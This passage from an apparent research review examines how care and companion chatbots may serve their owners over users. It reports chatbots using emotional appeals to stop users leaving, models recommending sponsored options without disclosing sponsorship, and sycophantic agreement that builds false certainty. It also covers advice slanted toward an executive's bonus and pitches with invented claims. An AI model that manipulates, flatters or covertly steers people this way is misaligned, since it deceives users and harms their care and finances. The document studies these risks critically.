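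Sharma and colleagues did not find that Claude had learned to single anyone out, and their ratings came only from people who chose to give them. Most of the cases were potential rather than confirmed harm, since the researchers could rarely see what happened after a conversation ended. Still, people with serious problems probably make up a larger share of a therapy chatbot's users than of a general chatbot's, so a care company has more reason to check separately how its AI treats them.

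### When users say goodbye

Companion apps already on the market provide some evidence. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers ran 200 of these conversations per app and checked how the chatbot replied to the goodbye.

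On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies used an emotional appeal to keep the user from leaving. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted that they had more to share, and some role-played grabbing the user by the arm. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, made no such appeals. It is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a social goal as well as profit.

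The audit is only weak evidence that the difference comes from how the apps make money. Flourish was the only app that didn't sell premium extras, and it also has a different purpose from the other five. Among those five, Chai had the lowest rate, even though the company had published its method for maximizing engagement. The audit also doesn't show whether companies designed these appeals or their models picked them up from fiction and role-play.

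De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the appeals work. They had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, after which they could leave or keep talking. On average, they stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages when the chatbot wished them well. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

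Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the pushier appeals. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after an appeal, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the "one more thing" message worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect does not depend on a long relationship.

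These tactics could drive customers away. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange with a fictional companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral goodbye and 74 after the arm-grabbing message. It was 43 after the curiosity hook, which was not significantly different from the neutral goodbye. A company that tested different farewells and tracked both minutes of use and cancellations would therefore probably drop the arm-grabbing and keep the hook. However, the participants saw only one message from an app they didn't use, and people who saw the same tactic every evening might tire of it.

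The heaviest chatbot users would also be the most likely to encounter a tactic used when someone says goodbye. People said goodbye in about 12 percent of all conversations on Flourish, but much more often in long ones.

In a care app, a message meant to keep the user talking could look like good clinical practice. Suppose a user says goodnight, and the chatbot replies that it has noticed something about the user's sleep. A careful therapist might say the same thing, so the user can't tell whether the company kept that reply because it helps people or because it keeps them in the app.

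### Telling well people that they need support

A chatbot can also keep people talking by making them think something is wrong with them. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) uses a standard economic model of persuasion to work out how often a chatbot that profits from engagement would do this.

In the model, a share p of users need emotional support. Users don't know whether they need it, but the chatbot has that information. It tells each user either that they need support or that they are fine. Users know how often it lies, but not whether it is lying to them. The chatbot gets a payoff of 1 whenever a user keeps talking. A user who needs support gets 1 − x from talking, a user who doesn't need it gets x from leaving, and a user who makes the wrong choice gets nothing. So a user keeps talking only if the chance that they need support is at least x.

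Suppose p is 0.2 and x is 0.5, so either right choice is worth 0.5. Of 1,000 users, 200 need support. If the chatbot tells them nothing, each user thinks they have a 20 percent chance of needing support. That is too low to make it worth talking further, so they all leave.

The chatbot gets the most engagement by telling all 200 users who need support that they need it, and telling 200 of the 800 well users the same thing. Half of the people who hear the message then need support, which is just enough to keep them talking. With more false alarms, users would stop believing the message. The chatbot therefore lies to 25 percent of well users. In general, this rate is p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x. Engagement is 40 percent, because 400 of the 1,000 users keep talking.

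| | Users who keep talking | Average payoff per user |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0% | 0.4 |
| Chatbot that lies as often as it can get away with | 40% | 0.4 |
| Honest chatbot | 20% | 0.5 |

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the lies do not make users worse off, which is true compared with having no chatbot. Without one, the 800 well users correctly leave and get 0.5 each, for an average of 0.4 across all users. With the lying chatbot, 200 users correctly stay and 600 correctly leave, so the average is still 0.4.

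But users would do better with an honest chatbot. All 200 people who need support would stay, all 800 others would leave, and everyone would get 0.5. If an honest chatbot tells a user that they need support, they have every reason to stay. The paper misses this because it treats an honest chatbot as if it were silent and assumes that nobody would talk to it. The lies reduce what users get by an average of 0.1 each, which is the whole benefit the chatbot could have given them.

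The loss would be larger if users trusted the chatbot completely. It could then tell all 1,000 that they need support, and they would all keep talking. Only the 200 who needed it would benefit, and the average payoff would fall to 0.1. Real users are probably somewhere in between, since they may suspect that a chatbot exaggerates but can't know how often.

The same arithmetic applies if the message is "you should see one of our therapists" and the owner earns a fee for each visit. An owner under capitation, which is paid a fixed amount per patient, benefits from fewer visits. With these numbers it would not need to lie, because users who get no message stay away on their own, including the 200 who need care. Both cases are predictions from theory that leave out liability and professional ethics, which would restrain a real company.

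A chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates perfectly rational users who talk to a chatbot about something they are unsure of. In some of its replies, the chatbot picks whatever best supports the opinion the user has just expressed. This makes the user more confident in that opinion and more likely to repeat it, and the chatbot then supports it again.

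When every reply was sycophantic and the chatbot could invent facts, half of the simulated users became at least 99 percent sure of something false within 100 rounds. Even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Limiting the chatbot to true facts made such false certainty less common but did not prevent it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might be flattering them also helped only partly.

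A depressed man who has stopped answering his friends might tell a chatbot that they have given up on him. The chatbot could mention the two friends who haven't called this month and leave out the one who has. Everything it told him would be true, so neither a rule that only bans false statements nor a company's promise that its AI never makes things up would protect him.

### Rebooking at Talkspace

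No care company has published a test like Chai's or Meta's. The closest public figure comes from Talkspace, where patients who listen to its AI-made podcasts, which offer three to five minutes of personalized tips, rebook at a 30 percent higher rate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce presents this as the podcasts' impact on engagement but describes no experiment.

The podcasts may simply be good care. People forget much of what they hear in a therapy session, and a reminder could help them practice between appointments. They might then come back because the therapy is working.

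The figure could also come entirely from who chooses to listen. Suppose committed patients book again 90 percent of the time and other patients 50 percent of the time, whether or not they hear a podcast. If 70 percent of listeners are committed, 78 percent of listeners will book again. If only 25 percent of non-listeners are committed, 60 percent of non-listeners will book again. Listeners are then 30 percent more likely to book again, even though the podcast has no effect.

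Or the podcast may work as advertising. It reaches patients soon after a session, in a personal tone, and reminds them that they have more to talk about. If Talkspace tested different podcasts and kept the one that led to the most bookings, it might choose one that ends with a hook like the chatbots' "one more thing." There is no evidence that Talkspace does this.

Talkspace could find out by giving the podcast to a random half of its patients and tracking everyone's bookings and symptoms for several months. If the patients with podcasts booked more sessions, the podcast would be good care if they also recovered better, but only a way to sell more therapy if they didn't. Bookings alone could mislead the company. A podcast that helped people recover in eight sessions instead of twelve would be better for patients, but a company that judged its podcasts by bookings would replace it.

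## Do AI advisers steer people towards what pays their owner?

An AI adviser can make money for its owner by recommending the owner's services when others would suit the person just as well. It can also recommend more care than the person needs, which pays under fee-for-service, or less, which pays under capitation.

Several experiments show that a conflict of interest can change what AI models recommend. Most involved flights, headphones or company budgets, and the researchers usually wrote the conflict into the model's instructions. None tested a care AI whose owner also employs clinicians.

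### When the instructions mention a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 AI models play the assistant on a flight-booking site. The instructions named airlines that paid the site a commission and encouraged the model to favor them, without ordering it to. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price.

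Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models gave the sponsored recommendation to customers who seemed well off 64 percent of the time, and to those who seemed poorer 49 percent of the time.

In a follow-up, the researchers varied the commission from 1 to 20 percent of the ticket price. The models' choices depended more consistently on the customer's wealth than on the size of the commission. If care AI behaves similarly, capping what an owner earns per referral might do little to reduce bias, because mentioning the owner's interest could be enough to bias the advice. However, some models favored the sponsor so often that a larger commission could hardly have raised the rate.

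When other customers asked to book a specific flight that had no sponsor, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but when the models brought up the sponsored one, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models least likely to recommend the sponsored flight, almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A care chatbot could similarly describe a therapist accurately and leave out who employs them.

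Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest reduced the problem in many cases, but even then GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time. A care company that instructs its AI to put patients first would still need to test whether it does.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1 percent.

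That trick works for flights because the table shows the price. A table of therapists could show fees and free appointments, but not who would help a particular person most. It might also include only clinics that the owner listed.

The two OpenAI models also promoted payday loans to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials where the instructions named payday lenders as sponsors. Most people would recognize that a payday loan is risky, but it is harder to recognize that an extra month in a hospital program is unnecessary, especially for someone who is already unwell.

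An audit can easily miss this kind of steering. In the first attempt by Maier and colleagues, the AI that graded the replies reached its word limit before giving a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was only 4.7 percent.

### Steering through the questions

An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested an AI that could influence a sale only by choosing which one question to ask. A simulated shopper with fixed preferences answered honestly, and then a separate AI that had no information about the sponsor chose between two products.

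In one of Li's examples, two pairs of headphones have the same battery life. One pair is much more comfortable, and the other is much better on a third feature. An assistant steering shoppers towards the comfortable pair can ask whether comfort matters more than battery life. A shopper who cares most about the third feature will truthfully answer "comfort" and end up with the wrong headphones.

Li compared three sets of instructions across 40 cases:

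| Instruction to the AI asking the question | Shoppers who got the sponsored product |
|---|---|
| Ask about a useful difference between the products | 40% |
| The platform benefits from one product, but stay helpful | 40% |
| Ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's | 70% |

The mild commercial instruction changed none of the choices. The targeted instruction left the shopper worse off in 12 of the 40 cases and better off in none.

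Li's null result is encouraging but limited. The study had 40 cases, all from one template, so it could have missed an effect that occurs in a few percent of conversations. The model also had more room to favor the sponsor in the flight experiments, because there it made the recommendation itself. Still, the result suggests that mentioning money in a model's instructions does not automatically make it ask slanted questions.

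A company could get its chatbot to ask slanted questions by telling it to. A chatbot owned by an online therapy business could ask whether someone would rather start this week or have evening appointments, and never ask whether they would prefer to meet a therapist in person. The final recommendation would still look reasonable. In Li's test, an AI judge rated all 20 of the targeted recommendations it reviewed as consistent with the shopper's answers. It detected the one-sided questions only when it assessed the questions separately.

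### Helping the boss earn a bonus

Models can also favor someone's interests even when their instructions tell them to be objective. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on projects such as research. Cutting the spending would raise this year's profit but lower profit in later years. A document showed that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating profit reached $9.8 million. Depending on the version, the instructions said the AI reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

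When projected profit fell just short of the target instead of just clearing it, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 percent of the project's budget. Models reporting to the auditor recommended cutting an extra 4.3 percent. The 3.8-point difference is the estimated effect of reporting to the person who gets the bonus, and its statistical significance is borderline (one-sided p = 0.065).

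A follow-up with four models gave clearer evidence. The AI always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. The shortfall increased the cuts by 12.2 points when the chief executive would benefit and by 4.2 points when the other executive would. This pattern did not appear in a decision that could not affect the bonus. Results varied by model, and three of the original eight showed no significant increase in cuts when reporting to the chief executive.

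So and Imas did not test medical decisions, and they list clinical escalation as future work. If the effect carries over, a care AI could become more likely to book hospital stays after reading that its owner had missed a target for patient days. The owner could reduce that risk by keeping such documents away from the AI. In the study, telling the models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence them cut the effect of the shortfall from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general reminder to consider all stakeholders made almost no difference.

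### Instructions and training

In all these experiments, the conflict was in text that the model read. An investigator who obtained a care company's instructions to its AI could look for a similar line about the owner's clinics. A preference from training would not appear there, so the investigator would have to test the AI's behavior to find it.

There is much less evidence on commercial goals that companies train into a model. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales agent that its developer trained on commercial conversations. A company-affiliated field study reported that Javo turned more of a website's engaged visitors into customers than a general model with the same tools. The study does not establish that the training caused the difference, and Tannenbaum works for Aiso, a company that monitors how brands appear in AI models' answers.

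The live tests at Chai and Meta are better evidence that training a chatbot on a business measure changes its replies, but those companies trained on engagement, not on bookings at company-owned clinics.

### Keeping patients in the network

Hospital companies and insurers call it "leakage" when patients go outside their network for care. A chatbot that recommends doctors and books appointments is an obvious tool for reducing it.

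In KFF's *Is AI Better for Patients?* (2026), Optum's chief executive, Patrick Conway, said that the company uses data and technology to find what care a patient needs and direct them to the right place, which could be "an Optum clinician," a hospital or somewhere else. Optum also uses technology to match patients with its roughly 4,000 mental health clinicians. Conway's description would fit both neutral advice and software that lists Optum's clinicians first. UHS has been more direct about its plans to refer Talkspace patients to its own services.

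Staying with one organization can be better for the patient. Conway told KFF that an official who had been to one of Optum's surgery centers praised it partly because it already had his primary care records. A surgeon with those records is less likely to repeat a test or miss a drug allergy. Conway also said that Kelsey-Seybold, Optum's clinic group in Houston, keeps its patients because they like it and can get nearly everything there, at lower cost and with better results. These are an executive's claims about his own company, but the reasoning is plausible.

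An insurer's network can include clinics it doesn't own, and patients usually save money by staying in the network, whoever owns the clinic. If an independent therapist and one from UnitedHealth's Optum are both in the network, the patient may pay the same for either, but UnitedHealth earns more if the patient chooses the Optum therapist.

A fall in leakage is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot gives good advice. If a hospital company introduces a chatbot and the share of patients who stay with its providers rises from 70 to 80 percent, some may have stayed because booking became easier, and others because the chatbot never mentioned a better clinic nearby. A vendor could advertise the same ten-point improvement in either case.

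A randomized trial comparing the chatbot with a list that treats outside clinics equally would show whether the chatbot left patients better off. An auditor with access to the chatbot could also give it the same patient's case many times, changing which clinic is labeled as the owner's in its instructions. If the recommendation shifted to whichever clinic had that label, the chatbot would be steering patients toward its owner's clinic.

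### More tests and fewer prescriptions

The best evidence that a slanted AI changes real medical care comes from a public hospital in Sichuan, China. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients a chatbot before their appointments. The main comparison covered 11,666 visits, and patients had access to the chatbot in about half of them.

The chatbot recommended diagnostic tests without any warning in 94.5 percent of its mentions of them, but it attached a caution to 88 percent of its mentions of antibiotics and 91 percent of those of traditional Chinese medicine. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned testing in 8.5 percent of their messages, while the chatbot brought it up in 58 percent of its replies.

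Doctors' decisions then moved in the same direction. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87 percent, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23 percent. Only 17 percent of those patients used the chatbot, so the estimated effects on users were about six times larger, a 27-point drop in the share of visits with a prescription and a 16-point rise in the share with a test. The changes were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' own health knowledge.

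Nobody at the hospital appears to have asked for this slant. Chen and colleagues infer that it comes from developers' fear of liability, since a harmful drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit while an unnecessary test costs the developer nothing. It could also be ordinary medical caution, because it is reasonable to test before treating and a chatbot cannot examine anyone. But caution varied widely when the researchers gave the same patient messages to six other models, which recommended medicines without a warning in 10 to 56 percent of mentions, depending on the model and its instructions.

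It is also unclear whether patients were better off. Overprescribing is common in China, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary. Total spending did not change significantly. Patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but they said they were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

The experiment did not test the effect of an owner's financial interest, but it shows how an owner could profit from a model's existing tendencies without adding a bias of its own. A company that earns fees from laboratory tests could choose a model that already encourages testing, while an owner paid a fixed amount per patient (capitation) might prefer one that advises more people to wait and see.

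### Disclosed and hidden objectives

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) studied experts who provide too little care, using an experimental market based on Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model of cheap and expensive treatments. The cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and the expensive one 6, and each customer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem. A cure was worth 10 to the customer, who could instead stay out of the market and receive 1.6. Without any rules, an expert could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

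An AI designed only to maximize the expert's earnings steered customers towards what paid the expert. It charged 5 and always gave the cheap treatment. Customers had a 50 percent chance of a cure worth 10, so their average gain was 5 − 5 = 0, and they would have been better off staying away. An AI designed to maximize the combined earnings of expert and customer set a top price of 8 but generally gave the right treatment, which left customers with at least 2.

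Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to the AI, and most did. Only some customers could see the AI's objective. These were the results without any rules:

| The AI's objective | Visible to customers? | Share of possible gains achieved | Average per customer | Average per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert chooses it | Yes | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Expert chooses it | No | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
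| Always the expert's earnings | Yes | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the expert's earnings | No | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When experts could choose the AI's objective, disclosure cut the share of customers who picked a self-interested AI from 53 to 11 percent. The share who picked an AI that maximized combined earnings rose from 20 to 58 percent. When every AI was self-interested, disclosure didn't improve the market's overall results, because customers had no better AI to switch to.

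Experts earned the most by using a self-interested AI and hiding its objective, so a company in that position would have little reason to disclose the objective voluntarily. When customers could verify which treatment they had received, experts earned the most by choosing an objective that customers could see. Care AI resembles this second case in one respect, since patients know whether they saw a therapist or only talked to a chatbot. A joint owner might therefore profit from disclosing an objective that patients like.

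However, customers in the experiment could rely on what they saw because Erlei controlled the software. A care company could publish an objective that sounds good and still choose the version of its AI that brings in the most revenue. The experiment also gave the AI, Anthropic's now outdated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a one-sentence objective, whereas a commercial chatbot may have pages of instructions. When the rules made experts liable for solving the customer's problem, disclosure no longer made a significant difference.

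### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute over whether AI leads to too little care concerns nH Predict, a naviHealth algorithm that UnitedHealth has used. It estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after a hospital stay, and it informs the insurer's decisions rather than advising patients. Medicare pays UnitedHealth a largely fixed amount for each Medicare Advantage member, so the company saves money when a stay ends sooner.

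The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used a flawed AI program to deny care to older patients. Payerchin reported that month in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

UnitedHealth says that the algorithm does not dictate how long patients can stay. Conway told KFF that software may approve care automatically, but that a clinician must make the final decision to refuse or redirect it. How much this protects patients depends on how often clinicians overrule the software.

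The case was still going in late September 2026. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, says in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that it had survived a major challenge and that the company had been forced to turn over internal information. The plaintiffs still have to prove their allegations.

Even an accurate prediction could lead to wrong denials if an insurer used an estimate for a group as a limit for each person. Suppose ten similar patients need between 8 and 30 days of care, and the algorithm correctly predicts a median of 17 days. If the insurer stops paying after 17 days, about five of the ten will lose care they still need.

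Potter notes that social media posts about the case have claimed the AI has a "90% error rate." That figure comes from the share of appealed denials that patients succeed in overturning, so it doesn't measure how many of all denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 stays, 100 patients appeal and 90 win. Nobody has checked the other 900 denials. Assuming the appeals were decided correctly, the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from 9 percent (if all 900 were correct) to 99 percent (if all 900 were wrong).

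The patients who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the error rate among appeals higher than the rate among all denials. But the sickest patients may be too ill to appeal, or have no relatives to do it for them, and their denials could be the worst mistakes. A successful appeal also does not always mean that the first decision was unreasonable, because the doctor may have sent new records after it.

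Independent doctors could estimate how often denials are wrong by reviewing a random sample, including ones that nobody appealed. If they checked 200 and found 60 wrong, the error rate would be about 30 percent, give or take 6 percentage points. To find out how much the algorithm contributed, they would also need to know what it had predicted for each patient and whether the insurer's clinicians had followed it.

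## Does competition make AI care better behaved?

Independent reviews of an AI's decisions are slow and expensive. Competition might correct some of the same problems at lower cost, because people who are unhappy with one chatbot can switch to another.

Competition could improve care AI if users switch to a rival when a chatbot flatters them, keeps them too long or sends them to the wrong clinic. It could also make care AI worse, because companies would compete on whatever users reward in the moment, which may be flattery or a feeling of attachment. No one has tested either possibility on therapy chatbots with competing owners, so the evidence comes from general chatbots, simulated audiences and economic theory.

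### Whether users choose flattery

The best-known evidence for the pessimistic view is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). In one experiment, 800 people in the United States discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that took either their side or the other person's. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its replies 9 percent higher and their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher.

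Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem. But they instructed their critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint of the same paper). Few people would want to return to a chatbot that harsh. The experiment doesn't show whether they would choose a very flattering chatbot over an ordinary one, which is closer to the choice they have in the market.

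Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested that choice in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave about 1,500 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest and how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary chatbot before some decisions, with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning before others, and with no chatbot before the rest.

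Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatting with an ordinary chatbot moved the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, closing about a fifth of the gap between them, even though the chatbot was sycophantic. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 percent predicted that the chat would push the two groups further apart, as it should if flattery makes people more extreme.

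| | Share of the chatbot's points that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups' choices (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | about 1.00 |

The extra flattery removed most of the effect of the advice, but it didn't make people more extreme than they would have been without a chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the ordinary chatbot and discounted its flattery. Participants became more accurate on questions with a right answer, and the groups converged more when the chatbot stated more facts. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more, perhaps because they knew how much agreement to expect.

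The study also looked for signs that companies were competing by making their models more sycophantic. The researchers sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, but models released since 2024 showed no trend towards more sycophancy. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although the second difference was only borderline significant. Model quality had a larger effect, with participants 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o.

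This is a serious problem for the pessimistic view. If more flattery always won more customers, users should prefer the more flattering version and newer models should flatter more, but neither is true here. Competition hasn't removed flattery either, since all 102 models showed some. This suggests companies have settled on roughly the amount most users like.

### Lonely and ill users

People who are lonely or ill may want more flattery from AI. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines six months of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the flattery irritating, but those dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirmation. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT gave them illness statistics when they asked, which left them caught in a spiral of anxiety.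 People who discuss flattery on Reddit are hardly typical, so the study can't be used to estimate how common either attitude is.

The conversations in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment lasted about three minutes, and none of the participants had been talking to the chatbot for months. They were also about subjects a chatbot can teach people about, such as tax and investing. But a chatbot's only information about a depressed man's friends comes from him, so it has few facts that could weaken his belief that they have given up on him. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery may do more harm in matters closer to people's identity.

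A company could also flatter some users more than others. Suppose 95 percent of users get a chatbot whose points are 62 percent supportive, and the other 5 percent, who are lonely, get one whose points are 77 percent supportive. This raises the average by less than one percentage point. Standard messages from an imaginary new user, like those in the comparison of 102 models, would not reveal the difference.

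### Training an AI to win an audience

Competition can also make AI less honest if its audience can't tell when it is lying. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of each text, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the version most of them preferred.

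Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons (two models and five kinds of harm), even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Real people also preferred one trained model's pitches to the original model's in 56 percent of 925 choices.

The paper's percentage increases can make the behavior sound more common than it was. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose by 189 percent, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. In the other model's posts, it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. Under one training method, a model's false claims in sales pitches rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent while it won almost no extra sales. A company that trains its AI this way could therefore make it less honest and gain almost nothing.

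The simulated customers never received the product, so they couldn't return it or avoid the seller next time. That makes the experiment a poor guide to the market for watch cases but a better one to therapy, which people can't easily judge even after they have had it.

Users could keep a chatbot more honest by checking its answers, but a lot depends on which answers they check. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company gains by shifting some answers towards what users already believe, even if users don't enjoy being agreed with. For example, a woman who thinks she has mild anxiety may consult a doctor only if the chatbot suggests something worse, so a company that wants to avoid visible mistakes has a reason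 to make the chatbot agree with her.

### Asking a second adviser

Someone who doubts a chatbot's advice can ask a second one and keep using the first. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares having one biased adviser with having two. The paper is about news, but its model could also describe a patient deciding whether to enter a hospital program.

Suppose θ measures how much the patient would gain from the program, which is worthwhile only when θ is above zero. The patient doesn't know θ, but a hospital company's AI has this information. The company wants more admissions. Its AI can exaggerate the benefit, but larger exaggerations do the company more harm, for example by increasing its legal risk.

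If the hospital AI is the only adviser, it gives the same recommendation to some people just below zero and some just above. They can't tell which group they are in, so they all enter the program. If there is also a second AI whose owner saves money when patients stay at home, comparing the two exposes some of the hospital AI's exaggeration. But the second AI exaggerates in the other direction, so some people who need the program stay at home.

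Sanesi and Vaccari find that a second adviser benefits the patient overall if that adviser has enough to lose by lying, or if the two advisers have equal and opposite biases and the same amount to lose by lying. However, a very skeptical patient can do better with one adviser. If she acts only on an extremely strong recommendation, the hospital company would have to exaggerate so much to admit someone who doesn't need the program that it would lose more than it gained. Few people in a mental health crisis are likely to be that skeptical.

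The best choice for a patient may not be the best for everyone combined. In a numerical example from the paper, applied to this case, a patient with a θ of −0.05 loses 0.05 by entering the program. The hospital company gains 0.75 and the rival company loses 0.15, so the three together gain 0.55. The hospital company also loses about 0.39 by exaggerating, which reduces the combined gain to 0.16. Across all patients, total welfare is slightly higher with this single misleading adviser than it would be if every patient knew their own θ.

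That conclusion is much weaker in health care, because most of the hospital's gain would be money from an insurer or the government. The model includes neither, and counting their losses could eliminate the total gain. The argument would be stronger if the treatment also helped other people, such as the children of a parent with an addiction.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that someone using several biased AIs can, under certain conditions, do about as well as with one that fully shares their goals. The main condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's own, so adding advisers does little good if they all have the same bias. Their example is a doctor who consults AIs from rival drug companies. Each AI favors its own company's drugs, but the biases cancel out if all the relevant companies take part.

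Whether the biases of care AIs cancel depends on how their owners are paid. Suppose a fee-for-service owner gains $60 from each visit and a capitated owner loses $120 on each. If the first has twice the weight of the second, the average bias is zero. But if five chains all earn $60 per visit, the average favors unneeded visits however the chains are weighted, and adding a sixth chain paid the same way would not reduce that bias.

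Collina and colleagues also study a user who tests every AI and then relies on the best one. In their model, competition to be chosen is enough to produce good advice if the condition on the AIs' goals holds. A patient would struggle to run such a test, but a large employer or insurer could compare results across thousands of people before choosing a chatbot for them.

### Advertising, subscriptions and referrals

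Two companies with the same rivals can still want different things from a conversation if they make money differently. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot company that decides whether to include an ad in each answer to a non-paying user. An ad brings in money immediately, while an answer without one makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The company earns the most by showing an ad only when the ad brings in more than the future revenue it puts at risk.

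For example, if an ad earns the company 5 cents and puts 3 cents of future revenue at risk, the company shows it. If a good rival makes users readier to leave, that risk might rise to 6 cents, and the company drops the ad. Zhang and colleagues find that stronger competition generally pushes companies towards answers without ads. In their simulations, a company that always shows ads earns more at first but ends up with fewer users and subscribers, and stopping later doesn't fully reverse the losses.

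Even with strong competition, ads persist on the questions where they earn the most. At the prices private equity-owned addiction centers gave Havlik and colleagues, a 30-day stay costs about $27,000, so such a center could pay a lot to reach someone who asks a chatbot about rehab. An AI company that sells only subscriptions isn't tempted by that advertising money, however many rivals it has. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI and Google have put ads in their AI products, while Anthropic has not.

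A joint owner can also earn money by having its AI recommend its clinics. These recommendations work much like ads, but users are less likely to resent them because they look like help. They also keep users with the company, whereas ads usually send them to other businesses. Competition could therefore drive out ads without stopping joint owners from steering users to their own clinics. This is only an inference, because the model doesn't include referrals.

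### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as rivals

General chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the most obvious limit on the power of joint owners such as UHS. Conlon and Schwardmann note that ChatGPT had a billion weekly users by 2026.

Competition limits prices. Talkspace will find it hard to charge more than $20 a month for Tee while other chatbots are free. But lower prices could lead to more steering. In the earlier threshold example, an owner lost an $80 subscription with each handover but earned an average of $20 from the visits that followed, for a net loss of $60. It also risked $400 in liability if it kept someone who needed a clinician. It therefore handed people over once their chance of needing one passed 15 percent (15 percent of $400 is $60), which was also the right threshold for society. If free rivals push the subscription price to zero, the same owner gains an average of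 $20 from each handover and wants to hand everyone over, whatever their chance of needing a clinician, which makes the chatbot mainly a way to find patients.

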